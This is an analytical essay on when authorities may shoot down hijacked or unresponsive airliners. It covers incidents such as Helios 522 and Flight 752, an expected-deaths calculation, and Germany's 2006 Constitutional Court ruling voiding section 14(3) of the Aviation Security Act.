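The officials had to decide how much danger such a small aircraft posed. In 1994 a man crashed a stolen Cessna 150 on the White House lawn, killing only himself. Shooting down the plane in 2005 over the city might have killed more people than letting it crash, unless it carried explosives or something worse.

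Leon Panetta, secretary of defense from 2011 to 2013, described a similar case in his memoir. A private pilot had strayed into closed airspace around President Obama and missed repeated warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panetta almost had to shoot down a US airplane*. The pilot understood the warnings only as aides were interrupting a meeting so that Panetta could authorize a shoot-down. Panetta wrote that he had been "petrified" of killing an amateur out for an afternoon flight. His account suggests that officials still took the decision to the secretary when there was time.

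### An airliner that did not answer

Helios Airways Flight 522 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague on August 14, 2005, with 121 people aboard. Technicians had left the plane's pressurization control on manual after a test, and the crew missed the setting in three checks, according to Cyprus Mail's *The downing of Flight 522*. As the plane climbed, the cabin air became too thin and the pilots lost consciousness. The plane flew on to Athens on autopilot and circled.

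Greek controllers saw an airliner near Athens that did not answer on any frequency. To Vima's *Helios Airways Flight 522* reports that officials flagged it at 10:25 as a possible "Renegade", the European military term for a civil aircraft suspected of being used as a weapon. Two F-16s took off and reached it about an hour after the alert.

*Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (AAIASB, 2006) describes what the fighter pilots saw. The captain's seat was empty, someone was slumped over the controls on the other side, and oxygen masks hung in the cabin. At 11:49 a man entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. He was probably Andreas Prodromou, a flight attendant who had stayed conscious with portable oxygen. A minute later the first engine ran out of fuel. The aircraft crashed into hills northwest of the airport at 12:03, killing everybody aboard.

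Greek authorities had to decide whether Helios 522's silence justified firing on it. The airliner did not respond for more than two hours, so General Arnold's September 11 message, read literally, would have covered it. What the fighter pilots saw in the cockpit indicated that an accident was much more likely than an attack, although a man taking the controls near Athens could have looked alarming to someone who saw only that. Armstrong told The Watch that the best way to judge intent was "putting eyes inside the cockpit". This requires a fighter close to the airliner, daylight or good lighting, and some time.

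### A stolen airliner with no passengers

On the evening of August 10, 2018, Richard Russell, a ground worker for Horizon Air, stole an empty 76-seat Q400 turboprop from Seattle-Tacoma airport. He flew it for a little over an hour, performing aerobatics over Puget Sound and talking to controllers, who tried to persuade him to land. Two F-15s from Portland intercepted him and tried to steer him toward the Pacific, but did not fire. Russell crashed on sparsely populated Ketron Island, killing only himself. The FBI later concluded that he had crashed on purpose.

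The plane carried no passengers, so the hardest objection to a shoot-down, that it would kill them, did not apply. The decision depended mainly on where the wreckage would fall and whether Russell might turn toward a crowd. Seattle's baseball stadium was hosting a concert that evening, but he had told the controllers he did not want to hurt anyone, and much of his flight was over water.

The good outcome alone doesn't prove that holding fire was right, because Russell could have changed his mind, and the fighters might then have had very little time to respond. The best argument for waiting is that the fighters were already close to him, so each extra minute of conversation added less risk than it would have if they had still been on the way.

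### A false hijack code

The most recent case began shortly after 11:00 on October 13, 2026, when a Corendon Boeing 737 flying from Corfu to Nuremberg sent transponder code 7500, which signals a hijacking. Controllers then called the cockpit and got no answer. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Alarm zu Flugzeug-Entführung lässt Kampfjets aufsteigen* reports that a NATO air command center in Spain warned Croatia, which sent a fighter to escort the airliner as far as Slovenia. Two German Eurofighters met it in German airspace. Police assumed it had been hijacked and closed Nuremberg airport.

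The airliner landed on schedule at about 12:10. The Eurofighters stayed overhead until it was clear that the plane would not take off again, and the police gave the all-clear nearly an hour after the landing. Investigators at first suspected that a faulty radio had sent the code. Two days later, *Corendon-Boeing fliegt nach falschem Entführungsalarm wieder* reported the police's revised explanation that the radio had failed and somebody in the cockpit had entered 7500 instead of 7600, the code for a radio failure.

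The radio failure explained both the code and the silence, which had looked like two separate signs of a hijacking. The aircraft's behavior was better evidence, and the airport's director said that its course had been unremarkable all the way from Corfu. A normal course would not have ruled out an attack on Nuremberg itself, because an airliner can follow its flight plan until the last few miles if the target is near its destination.

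The authorities had to decide whether a hijack code justified more than an escort. They treated it as a reason to investigate, which was plainly right in this case. Even a genuine code means only that the plane has been hijacked, and many hijackers have wanted to land. A hijacking can also happen without the code, since none of the four crews on September 11 managed to send it.

### Flight 752: a missile unit fires without approval

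Nobody fired in any of these cases. On January 8, 2020, Iran's air defenses shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard.

A few hours earlier, Iran had launched missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Its forces expected retaliation, but the government had left the airspace open to civil flights. According to Iran's final accident report, published in March 2021, the crew of a mobile missile launcher near Tehran had moved it and not realigned it properly with north. The launcher's bearings were therefore off by 107 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city from the southwest.

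The operator tried to report the target to the coordination center, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the center, but he fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile about half a minute later. In 2021, a Canadian government team concluded that the person in charge of the launcher had probably acted on his own, but it also blamed senior officials for the conditions that made the mistake possible. An Iranian court convicted the unit's commander in 2023.

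The downing of Flight 752 was a different kind of error from the one that worries NORAD. The launcher's crew mistook the plane for a hostile target such as a cruise missile, so they did not think they were choosing between the lives of passengers and people on the ground. A commander dealing with a hijacking usually knows the target is an airliner and has to judge what the person at the controls intends. A fighter pilot can also look at the aircraft, whereas the Iranian operator had only a radar display.

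The requirement for approval failed because nothing physically prevented the crew from firing without it. Other systems that rely on a distant official's permission could fail the same way, especially when the people holding the weapon believe they are under attack and cannot reach that official. But the case is weak evidence about delegating the decision, because the Iranian rules had not delegated it to the unit, and a trained regional commander with several sources of information is much better placed to decide than a launcher crew with a misaligned radar.

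### How likely an attack must be before firing saves lives

A calculation shows how sure of an attack a commander would need to be before ordering an airliner shot down. Suppose n people are aboard and m people would die at its target. If a fighter shoots the airliner down, everybody aboard dies and the debris kills k people on the ground. If nobody fires, there is a probability p that the airliner is making an attack, which would kill n + m people. If it is not making an attack, everybody lives.

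The expected number of deaths is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Firing costs n + k lives.
- Holding fire costs p × (n + m) lives.

Firing therefore lowers expected deaths only if p is greater than (n + k)/(n + m). The table applies this to several cases. All the figures for deaths from debris are assumptions, as are the numbers of people at risk at the target, except at the Pentagon.

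| Case | n | k | m | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and a large building | 150 | 10 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Airliner and a smaller target | 150 | 10 | 200 | 46% |
| American 77 and the Pentagon | 64 | 10 | 125 | 39% |
| Stolen aircraft with only a pilot aboard | 1 | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Light aircraft over a city | 2 | 10 | 5 | Never |

The threshold depends heavily on what the target is, which a commander may not know. For the light aircraft, the debris would kill more people than the attack, so firing makes things worse even if the attack is certain. The Iranian crew who fired on Flight 752 apparently believed that nobody was aboard (n = 0). That lowers the threshold to k/m, so misidentifying the aircraft also made firing seem much easier to justify.

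Even 14% is high compared with the chance that an alarm is real. At 135 scrambles a year, NORAD would have scrambled fighters about 1,620 times in the mission's first twelve years, and no airliner was used in an attack in that time. If an event has not happened in N independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/N, which here is 3/1,620, or just under 0.2% per scramble.

A probability of 0.2% is odds of about 1 to 540, and the 14% threshold is odds of about 1 to 6. Firing therefore lowers expected deaths only if the evidence about a particular aircraft raises the odds of an attack roughly 90-fold, or about 450-fold for the smaller target. These are minimums, because 0.2% is an upper bound and the true base rate could be well below it.

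This is only an illustration. NORAD scrambled more often in the early years than in 2013, which would lower the bound. Most of the scrambles were for small planes, so the rate for airliners could be higher or lower. Past alarms are also weak evidence about a new group that has found a way into the cockpit. A commander who had just learned of two attacks elsewhere, as on the morning of September 11, would rightly start from a much higher probability.

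Still, the calculation is useful for judging particular warning signs. If half of all real attacks would produce a hijack code and one false alarm in a hundred does so by mistake, the code would raise the odds of an attack 50-fold, to a probability of about 8%, which is below the threshold. Radio silence may add little to that probability, because the two signs can have the same cause, as they did at Nuremberg. The evidence is far stronger if an airliner leaves its route, ignores the fighters beside it and dives toward a crowded building, though the dive may come too late for anybody to act on it.

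### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that everybody aboard dies if the attack is real and nobody fires. But passengers may retake the aircraft, and since September 2001 they have had good reason to try. If they had a one in four chance of regaining control and landing safely, the first threshold would rise from 14% to about 19%. Passengers can also stop an attack before it reaches the cockpit. When Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001, passengers and crew overpowered him. The airliner landed safely in Boston, escorted by fighters.

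Waiting can also bring better information, but the formula models the choice as a single, final decision. Suppose the probability of an attack is 20%, already above the 14% threshold. Firing at once would result in 160 expected deaths, and never firing would result in 230. If a fighter pilot could look into the cockpit and learn whether an attack was under way with time left to shoot, expected deaths would fall to 32, because only a real attacker's aircraft would be shot down.

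The pilot may lose the chance to shoot while looking. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of losing the shot is above about 65%. A real look would be less conclusive, so the true limit would be lower. Even so, being above the threshold is not by itself a reason to fire immediately. Fighters that arrive early can stop an attack more easily, and their pilots have more time to look, which makes a mistaken shoot-down less likely. When the governor's plane approached Washington, even a correct radar label would have been enough to identify it.

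Some people make a more basic objection, that a government may not add up lives in this way at all, because the passengers have done nothing to lose their claim to its protection. Better estimates of n, m, k and p would not resolve this objection. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view in 2006.

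## Germany's 2005 law and the 2006 ruling against it

On January 5, 2003, a 31-year-old psychology student stole a two-seat motor glider at gunpoint from a small airport near Frankfurt and began circling over the city's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's headquarters unless he was allowed to call the United States. He told a television station that he wanted to draw attention to Judith Resnik, an American astronaut who died in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. A police helicopter and two air force jets circled the glider. According to CBS News' *German Hijacking Scare*, the authorities ordered thousands of people out of the main railway station, two opera houses and several skyscrapers, though the skyscrapers were mostly empty because it was a Sunday.

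According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), it took about half an hour to establish that the hijacker was a confused man acting alone. He got his telephone call, landed at Frankfurt's main airport and let the police arrest him. He later said he had wanted to kill himself by crashing the plane, so the flight was more dangerous than its peaceful ending suggests. A judge sent him to a psychiatric unit, according to DW's *Terror Scare Pilot Unfit for Trial* (2003).

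### A law without a constitutional amendment

The jets over Frankfurt could not legally have fired, because Article 87a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the armed forces act for purposes other than defense only where the Basic Law expressly allows it. Eight days after the flight, DW's *Germany Debates Army's Role After Terror Scare* (2003) reported that Defense Minister Peter Struck was considering a wider role for the military at home.

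The conservative opposition, the CDU/CSU, wanted to amend the Basic Law so that the armed forces could help against many kinds of terrorism, while the government wanted to deal only with attacks from the air. Neither side had the two-thirds majority that an amendment needs. The lawyer Burkhard Hirsch, in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Gesetz zur Neuregelung von Luftsicherheitsaufgaben*, argued that the government avoided the need for an amendment by presenting the use of fighter jets as help for the police. Policing is mainly the job of Germany's states, and Article 35 of the Basic Law lets the armed forces assist them in natural disasters and "especially grave accidents".

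Hirsch's text is his complaint against the law, so it is not neutral, but the bill's history largely supports him. The states and the CDU/CSU repeatedly proposed amendments, which failed, and the final law placed the fighters under the heading of support and administrative assistance. According to the case note *Aerial Security Law*, the government cited both September 11 and the Frankfurt flight, and said it wanted to clarify responsibilities and speed up decisions.

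The Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, passed the bill in June 2004. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, objected that it would confuse responsibilities without making anybody safer, and the Bundestag overrode the objection in September. President Horst Köhler signed the law in January 2005 despite doubts about using the armed forces at home and killing innocent passengers. He suggested that the Constitutional Court examine it.

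### The steps before a shoot-down

The new Aviation Security Act was the first part of a larger law, the *Act on the Reorganisation of Aviation Security Tasks* (2005). Sections 13 to 15 set out what the armed forces could do about a renegade aircraft and in what order.

| Step | What the armed forces could do | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Military help, section 13 | Support the police in the air, if an incident gave reason to expect an especially grave accident | For one state, the defense minister at that state's request; for several states, the federal cabinet, or the defense minister if the cabinet could not decide in time |
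| 2. Check and warn, section 15(1) | Inspect the aircraft, warn it and try to redirect it | The chief of the air force, under a general authorization from the minister |
| 3. Force it away or down, section 14(1) | Push it off course, make it land, threaten to fire, fire warning shots | The chief of the air force, if the minister had authorized him |
| 4. Shoot it down, section 14(3) | Use armed force directly against the aircraft | Only the defense minister, or the cabinet member standing in |

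The air force could move to the third step only after warnings and attempts at redirection had failed. It always had to choose the measure likely to do the least harm. It could take the last step, shooting the aircraft down, only if the circumstances suggested that somebody meant to use the aircraft against human life and there was no other way to avert the danger. The chief of the air force had to tell the minister immediately about any situation that might lead to the third or fourth step.

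Under the 2005 law, the defence minister could delegate authority for warning shots in advance, but not the order to destroy the aircraft. Since 2001, American rules had allowed a regional general to give that order when there was no time to consult superiors. In Germany, a politician had to give it even when time was short.

Section 14(3) did not mention passengers. Hirsch thought the drafters had left them out to hide what the law allowed, which he called "finaler Rettungstotschlag", or "final rescue manslaughter". The phrase plays on the German police term for a shot that kills a hostage-taker to save the hostage.

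The governing parties disagreed about what they had passed. The Greens told the Court that they had voted for the clause on the understanding that it did not permit killing innocent people. In the full German judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 1 BvR 357/05 (Erster Senat)* (2006), the judges rejected this reading because the wording contained no such limit and the government's explanatory memorandum referred to the danger to people in the aircraft without distinguishing attackers from victims. At the hearing, most of the Bundestag's representatives had also confirmed that the clause covered innocent passengers, at least in theory.

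### Six people who flew often

Hirsch, a former vice president of the Bundestag, represented the six people who challenged section 14(3). The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) published their names only as initials. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), describes them as four lawyers (including Hirsch), a patent attorney and a flight captain.

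Anyone who challenges a German statute before an official has applied it must show that it presently and directly affects their own basic rights. The complainants said that they often flew for work and private reasons. The Court accepted that this made it sufficiently likely that the clause would affect them, and held that they could not be expected to wait until they became its victims.

Hirsch had tried to show that the risk was real. The defense ministry had confirmed that interceptors were approaching civil aircraft up to three times a month even before the law took effect. One fighter wing counted 250 alarms and 20 takeoffs between January and November 2004. On January 5, 2005, two years to the day after the Frankfurt flight, two German Phantom fighters intercepted a Maersk Boeing 737 that had lost radio contact. It was flying from Lisbon to Copenhagen. The fighter pilots could not reach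 the crew, and the light was too poor for visual contact. The radio silence lasted 45 minutes and had a technical cause. The airline pilots had kept flying toward their destination, as international rules required.

These cases prove that a fault could lead armed fighter jets to intercept an ordinary passenger flight, but not that a minister had ever come close to ordering a shoot-down. The Court's standard for likelihood was therefore generous. But a stricter one would have made the clause almost impossible to challenge, because only people aboard an aircraft that the air force was about to destroy could have sued.

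### No power to use military weapons at home

The Court heard the case in November 2005 and declared section 14(3) void on February 15, 2006. Dieter Wiefelspütz, who had steered the law through the Bundestag with Interior Minister Otto Schily, called the decision the worst political defeat of his life, according to Humanistische Union's *Abermals Nachhilfe aus Karlsruhe*.

The judges gave two separate reasons for ruling against the clause. The first was that the federation had no power to pass it. The government had based the law on Article 35, so the judges had to decide what kind of help that article allowed.

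The Court agreed with the government on two disputed points. It held that an especially grave accident could be one that someone caused on purpose. It also held that the armed forces could act before an accident happened if a disaster was almost certain, although the governments of Bavaria and Hesse had argued that the forces could help only afterward.

The Court rejected the government's position on weapons. Under Article 35, the armed forces help the states with a police task, so the Court concluded that they could not use weapons different in kind from those of the police. They could use the weapons that state law gives the police, but not a fighter jet's guns and missiles.

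The history of the article supported this reading. Parliament added the relevant passages in 1968, with the Hamburg flood of 1962 in mind. An early draft had said that soldiers would serve "as police forces". The phrase disappeared when a committee moved the provision to another part of the Basic Law, but the committee wanted to make armed deployments at home harder and to allow military force there only against rebel groups with military weapons. Its examples of what soldiers might do under the provision were closing off endangered property and directing traffic.

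The Court also found fault with who made the decision. When a danger threatens more than one state, Article 35 gives the decision to the federal government, meaning the chancellor and the ministers acting together. The Bundestag itself had said that an airliner at cruising speed would inevitably cross several states, so this rule would usually apply. Yet the Act let the defense minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, whenever the cabinet could not act in time, which the drafters expected to be the normal situation.

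The judges did not accept urgency as a reason to let one minister decide in place of the cabinet. In their view, the shortage of time showed that a shoot-down could not usually go through the procedure that the Basic Law required. This strict reading of the constitution left Germany with no lawful procedure fast enough for the case that the law was meant to cover. The Court addressed the use of military weapons and the cabinet's role again in decisions of 2012 and 2013.

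In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, the law professor Oliver Lepsius praised this part of the ruling for keeping the roles of soldiers and police separate. He also wrote that the Court had refused to stretch the word "defense" to cover terrorist attacks. He is right about the result, but the judges did not decide in this case what would count as defense. They reasoned that section 14(3) was not about defense because the law relied on Article 35, which covers deployments other than defense.

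### Why the Court went on to human dignity

The lack of legislative power was enough to void the clause, but parliament could have fixed that by amending Article 35 with a two-thirds majority, as the opposition had wanted all along. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids parliament from removing the principle of human dignity by amendment. Lepsius thought the judges ruled on human dignity as well for this reason, and because the public expected an answer on it.

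The argument has five steps:

1. Everybody has a right to life, and every life is equally valuable. Parliament may limit this right by statute.
2. Any such statute must respect human dignity. Everybody has dignity, whatever their condition and however long they have left to live.
3. Respect for dignity forbids the state to turn a person into a mere object by denying their standing as somebody with rights and a value of their own.
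4. The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft are helpless. If the state shoots them down, it uses their deaths as a means of saving other people and disposes of their lives without giving them any say.
5. This treats them as mere objects, so a statute that permits it violates their right to life read together with human dignity.

The Basic Law lets statutes limit the right to life, which seems to favor the government. The Bundestag argued that the state could therefore lawfully kill a smaller number of people to save a larger one, but only in an extreme emergency. If the right to life had been the only right at issue, the court might have decided the case by weighing the two groups against each other.

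The second step rules out that argument because, as Lepsius explains, the right to life comes with a clause allowing limits, but the guarantee of dignity does not. Once a measure violates dignity, no benefit can justify it, so a calculation that firing would lower the expected number of deaths cannot make the order permissible, however many people on the ground are at risk. The complainants had argued more bluntly that the state may not kill people because they are fewer than those it hopes to save.

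The third step is the object formula, an old rule in German law. The formula is vague, and the Court said that each situation has to be examined to see whether somebody is being treated as an object. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

The Bundestag argued that it was the hijackers who robbed the passengers of their dignity, by making them instruments for killing others. It said the state was only reacting and would violate the passengers' dignity only if it showed contempt for their worth as people. The Court agreed about the hijackers but held that the state would also treat the passengers as objects, because they could escape neither the hijackers nor the minister's order.

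The court's reasoning is persuasive about the passengers' helplessness, but less persuasive about the claim that the state would be using their deaths as a means. As critics have argued, shooting down the aircraft would protect people on the ground just as well if only the hijackers were aboard. The judges seem to have thought it enough that the state would deliberately kill innocent people who could do nothing to prevent it.

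Bavaria and Hesse wanted the clause struck down because they thought the federation lacked the power to enact it. They did not share the complainants' view of dignity, and thought the Basic Law did not absolutely rule out force against a hijacked airliner.

### Four arguments for firing

The Court then considered several arguments that might have saved the clause. One was that people who board an aircraft consent to the risk. The federal government had said that passengers must know the danger they are exposing themselves to when air travel is under threat. The judges called the idea that passengers agree to be shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". Knowing about a risk is different from agreeing to be killed if it occurs, and people who fly for work often have little choice about flying.

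A stronger argument was that the passengers would die anyway. According to Hirsch, Schily had said at a press conference in January 2005 that the law did not weigh one life against another, because the passengers were already as good as dead.

The Court held that the Basic Law protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live, so the state could not kill the passengers even if it knew for certain that they had only ten minutes to live. It also doubted that anybody could know this, because the uncertainty about what was happening aboard would extend to how long the passengers had left and whether they could still be saved.

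The second answer is easier to accept, and events in Germany gave it some support. In July 2004 a hijacker forced an airliner to divert to Munich by claiming that his mobile phone was a bomb. While armed fighters circled, a passenger kicked him out of the open door onto the tarmac. The incident is a weak comparison with an airliner diving at a city, because the aircraft was already on the ground, but it shows that passengers can end a hijacking themselves. The first answer must also hold in the hardest case, when the passengers really have no hope. Many people who accept the ruling in general find it difficult there, because the passengers would lose only minutes of life to save people on the ground who may have decades left.

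The government had also argued that the passengers were "as it were" part of the weapon, inseparable from the aircraft that threatened others. The judges reacted more sharply to this than to anything else, saying it openly treated the victims as parts of a thing instead of as human beings. The government may have meant only that nobody could hit the weapon without hitting the passengers. That is true, but it does not explain why the passengers should have lost their claim to protection.

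The best argument for the clause was that people on the ground also have a right to life, and that the state has a duty to protect them from attack. The government said this duty was no weaker than its duty not to kill, so parliament could decide how to resolve the conflict between the two.

The Court replied that the two duties work differently. The state usually has wide discretion in how it protects people. In special cases where only one effective means is left, the duty to protect can require the state to use it, but only if the constitution permits it. The constitution does not permit killing innocent passengers, so the duty to protect cannot require it. By killing them, the state would also fail to protect the passengers, who are victims of the same attack.

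This answer depends on the earlier argument about dignity. If shooting down the aircraft did not violate the passengers' dignity, the state's duty to protect people on the ground would count for much more. The ruling thus accepts that the state may have to let an attack kill people it could have saved, possibly far more than were aboard.

Lepsius concluded that the constitutional duty to protect was close to losing all legal force, which seems too strong. The judges repeated that the state must protect every life, and they relied on that duty to explain why the state could shoot down an aircraft with only attackers aboard.

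### Uncertain facts and very little time

The pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the Court that officials could seldom be certain that a dangerous hijacking was under way. Much would depend, it said, on whether the crew managed to report it. Interceptors could not safely come very close, and what their pilots saw would be vague even in good weather. Officials could only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. If the minister waited for firm evidence, the order to fire would come too late, so the system could work only if the minister was prepared to give that order prematurely.

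The cabin crew union, UFO, added that news from the cabin would have to reach the ground through the cockpit, possibly from people the hijackers were threatening. The situation could change within seconds, long before the minister heard about it.

The Court found this convincing, partly because of the Act's own safeguards. Checking, warning, redirecting and forcing down an aircraft all take time and involve many people, and Germany is small. The judges feared that the "immense" pressure would lead to hasty decisions. Lepsius put rough numbers on it:

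- The alarm would take about 15 minutes.
- The fighters would need about another 15 minutes to reach the aircraft.
- An airliner can cross the whole of Germany in about 60 minutes.

That leaves at most half an hour for every other step, even if someone raises the alarm as the aircraft crosses the border and its target is on the far side of the country. If hijackers seized an aircraft 30 minutes from their target, the fighters would arrive at about the time it hit.

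Lepsius went further and called the law symbolic, because it assumed a situation that would hardly ever occur. He said it was almost impossible to look into a cockpit from another aircraft. Greek pilots flying beside the Helios airliner had done so three months before the hearing, but they had far more time than a hijacker diving at a city would allow.

The text of the ruling suggests that it does not depend on these practical doubts, some of which better cameras or faster communications might one day remove. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that it was inconceivable for a statute to authorize the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "if need be even" while accepting such uncertainties. The doubts counted further against the clause, but it would have been unconstitutional even with perfect information.

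### Aircraft with only attackers aboard, or nobody

The Court found that shooting down a plane does not violate human dignity if the aircraft is unmanned or carries only people who mean to use it as a weapon. It considered the first case self-evident. In the second, it reasoned, the attackers have chosen to attack, so holding them responsible for the consequences treats them as people who make their own decisions rather than as objects. They can also save themselves at any moment by turning away or landing.

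The judges also thought that uncertainty mattered less in this case. If the suspicion was wrong, the people in control of the aircraft could easily show it by obeying the fighter jets, without a frightened cabin crew having to get a message to the ground. If there was no sign of innocent people aboard, any remaining doubt about the attackers' motives counted against them, because they had caused it.

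This reasoning fits a terrorist well but some other pilots badly. A pilot flying alone who has lost consciousness cannot turn away, and one with a broken radio may not understand what the fighter pilots want, yet neither has chosen to attack anyone. The Court gave some protection against shooting down such pilots by mistake, because it required certainty that the legal conditions for firing existed, but it did not discuss a lone pilot who could not respond.

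Next the Court asked whether shooting down attackers would be proportionate, the usual German test for limits on a basic right. It found that saving lives was an important enough purpose, and that there could be cases in which only shooting them down would achieve it. The interference with the attackers' rights was less serious because they were responsible for their own situation, while people in the target area usually had no way to escape.

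The minister would also have to consider people on the ground. According to statements in the proceedings, nobody should fire if falling debris was certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area. The Court did not reject the clause for this reason, since an aircraft might be over open country or water, and left the risk to be weighed in each case.

Only the hijacker was aboard the motor glider whose flight over Frankfurt led to the law, so human dignity would not have prevented the air force from shooting it down, although the danger from falling debris might have. The Court still struck down all of section 14(3), including its application to attackers flying alone and to drones, because the lack of federal power applied to every kind of aircraft.

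### Criminal liability and war

The ruling decided what parliament may authorize but left open what should happen to a minister who ordered a shoot-down anyway, or to the pilot who carried it out. The Court said expressly that it did not have to judge such an act under criminal law.

The Bundestag had seen section 14(3) as a legal justification for the minister and the soldiers who carried out the order. They lost that protection when the court struck down the clause. Under the judgment, a criminal court could still decide that they had acted unlawfully but did not deserve punishment, but nobody could promise them this in advance.

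Even before the ruling, the soldiers' association, the Deutscher BundeswehrVerband, complained that the law did not reliably protect pilots from criminal investigations or lawsuits, including suits in foreign courts. The association also saw a conflict between a soldier's duty to obey and his own conscience. Some pilots were more confident. Hirsch quotes a newspaper report in which members of one fighter wing said they would shoot down an airliner with 200 or 300 passengers if ordered to and would "probably" go unpunished, an expectation they had less reason to hold after the February 2006 ruling.

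The Court also confined its ruling to deployments outside war. One argument for the clause had been that citizens may have to give their lives if nothing else can save the state and its legal order from destruction. The judges did not need to decide whether the Basic Law contains such a duty, because the Act dealt with grave accidents, which criminals or mentally ill people might cause as easily as terrorists. In their view, even a politically motivated attack that fell under the Act would not threaten the existence of the state.

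It is unclear how the ruling applies to an attack on the scale of September 11. Those attacks did not come close to destroying the United States, so on the Court's description, a similar attack on Germany could still be a grave accident, and shooting down an airliner with passengers aboard would be forbidden. But a government that called the attack an act of war could argue that Article 35 did not apply and that the Court had never ruled on the passengers' dignity in such a case.

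## The dispute over the ruling

People who argue about the 2006 ruling often merge three questions: whether a law may authorize a shoot-down, whether a minister or pilot who carries one out anyway acts wrongly, and whether a court should punish them. The answers can differ, since someone could consistently think that no law should permit a shoot-down, that ordering one would be wrong, and that nobody should go to prison for it.

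The ruling dismayed some lawmakers. According to Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*, Binninger of the CDU said that Germans might now have to watch an airliner fly into a building. Hofmann, another member of parliament, was upset that the Court accused him of ignoring the passengers' dignity when he had wanted to save lives. He still wanted a special law because he thought the responsibility must not fall on the fighter pilot.

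### Passengers with minutes to live

The Court answered that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. This did not satisfy critics who thought the passengers had almost nothing left to lose.

Schulze Zurmussen (2026), in *Ferdinand von Schirach*, describes a more careful version of the objection from Erb and Neumann, criminal lawyers who have written commentaries on the relevant part of the German criminal code. Both accept that every life is equally valuable but deny that this makes it wrong to count lives. They do not think a larger number is enough by itself to justify firing, and rely instead on the fact that the passengers can no longer be saved while the people on the ground still can. On their view, a pilot who fires protects the only people he still can, without treating the passengers' lives as worth less.

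A surgeon could make much the same argument for killing a dying patient whose organs would save several others. Erb and Neumann reply that the passengers and the people on the ground face the same danger, whereas the dying patient has nothing to do with the other patients' illnesses. This distinguishes the two cases, but it does not really explain why the passengers should lose their protection because they share a danger with the people on the ground.

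Another criminal lawyer, Rogall, went further in 2008 and treated the passengers as part of the aircraft, applying a German civil law rule that lets people destroy someone else's property if it is the source of a danger. Most commentators reject the idea. Neumann and Merkel (2007), in *§ 14 Abs. 3 Luftsicherheitsgesetz*, argue that a person must have contributed to the danger in a way that others can fairly hold against them, and that booking a flight is too ordinary to count.

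A few more minutes of life may also matter more than people who make this objection assume. People aboard United 93 used their last minutes to telephone their families and then attack the hijackers. A missile fired five minutes earlier would have cut off those calls, and nobody outside the aircraft could have known whether the revolt would succeed.

Neumann accepts much of this in practice. He thinks officials can seldom be sure enough that the passengers are beyond saving, so a shoot-down would hardly ever be justified. He therefore disagrees with the Court about a flight that is certainly hopeless, but probably not about most of the flights a minister would have to judge. Erb would also demand strong evidence, but thinks a trial court would probably have to give the accused the benefit of any doubt that remained afterward.

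### The duty to people on the ground

Josef Isensee, one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers, was the ruling's sharpest critic. He argued that the Court could make the passengers' dignity absolute only by ignoring the dignity of the people on the ground. In his view, the ruling gave hostage-takers safe conduct and forced the state, which exists above all to keep its citizens safe, to stand idle in an emergency while letting it disclaim responsibility.

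Hörnle's *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007) sets out this objection more clearly. The passengers have a right not to be killed by the state, and the people on the ground have a right to its protection. Hörnle argues that an appeal to rights cannot settle a conflict between the two, so state officials may legitimately save the greater number. A private person who shot down the aircraft would commit a criminal wrong, although the law should excuse it. The reason for the distinction seems to be that only the government owes protection to both groups, though many people would expect a government to have less freedom to kill innocent people than a desperate individual.

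The usual reply is that a right not to be killed is stronger than a right to be saved. Otherwise, the police would be allowed to kill a bystander to free five hostages, which hardly anybody accepts. The airliner is a harder case because the passengers, unlike the bystander, would probably die anyway. Hörnle's argument is therefore much more persuasive if the passengers are beyond saving, but it faces the same difficulty of knowing whether they are.

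Isensee's phrase "safe conduct" is too strong, because fighters may still intercept a hijacked airliner and try to turn it away, and officials can evacuate the likely targets, as they did in Frankfurt in 2003. But the phrase does fit an attack that leaves no time to evacuate.

Lepsius, who largely approved of the ruling, wrote that the Court had denied parliament "the right to make tragic choices" and that whoever has to decide "cannot rest upon the authorization of the law". He also thought judges should invoke dignity only as a last resort, because doing so leaves parliament almost no room to regulate. His worry applies here because parliament cannot write even a narrow rule for the clearest cases. The dispute has therefore moved into criminal law, where courts judge people after the event.

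### What a traveler would choose beforehand

Another argument for allowing a shoot-down is that travelers, before they board, do not know whether they will one day be in a hijacked aircraft or underneath one, so each might prefer a rule that lowers their overall risk of dying. If the aircraft were shot down, its passengers would die under a rule they would have chosen themselves.

Suppose a suspicious aircraft is making an attack with probability p. Let x be a person's chance of being aboard and y her chance of being at the target. For simplicity, ignore falling debris and the possibility that the passengers regain control.

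- If nobody fires, she dies with probability p × (x + y).
- If a fighter shoots the aircraft down, she dies with probability x.

A person who wants the best chance of surviving should prefer firing only if p, the probability that the hijackers will crash the plane into their target, is greater than x/(x + y), where x is her chance of being aboard and y is her chance of being at the target. With 150 people aboard and 1,000 at the target, somebody equally likely to be any one of them would want the fighter pilot to fire if p was above 13%. For a frequent flyer who is ten times as likely to be aboard but no more likely to be at the target, the threshold is 60%. Somebody who never flies has a threshold of zero and would want the pilot to fire on the slightest suspicion.

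Travelers would not all choose the same rule, even if each cared only about staying alive. The six people who challenged the German law said they flew often, which gave them more reason than most to want a high threshold for shooting down a plane.

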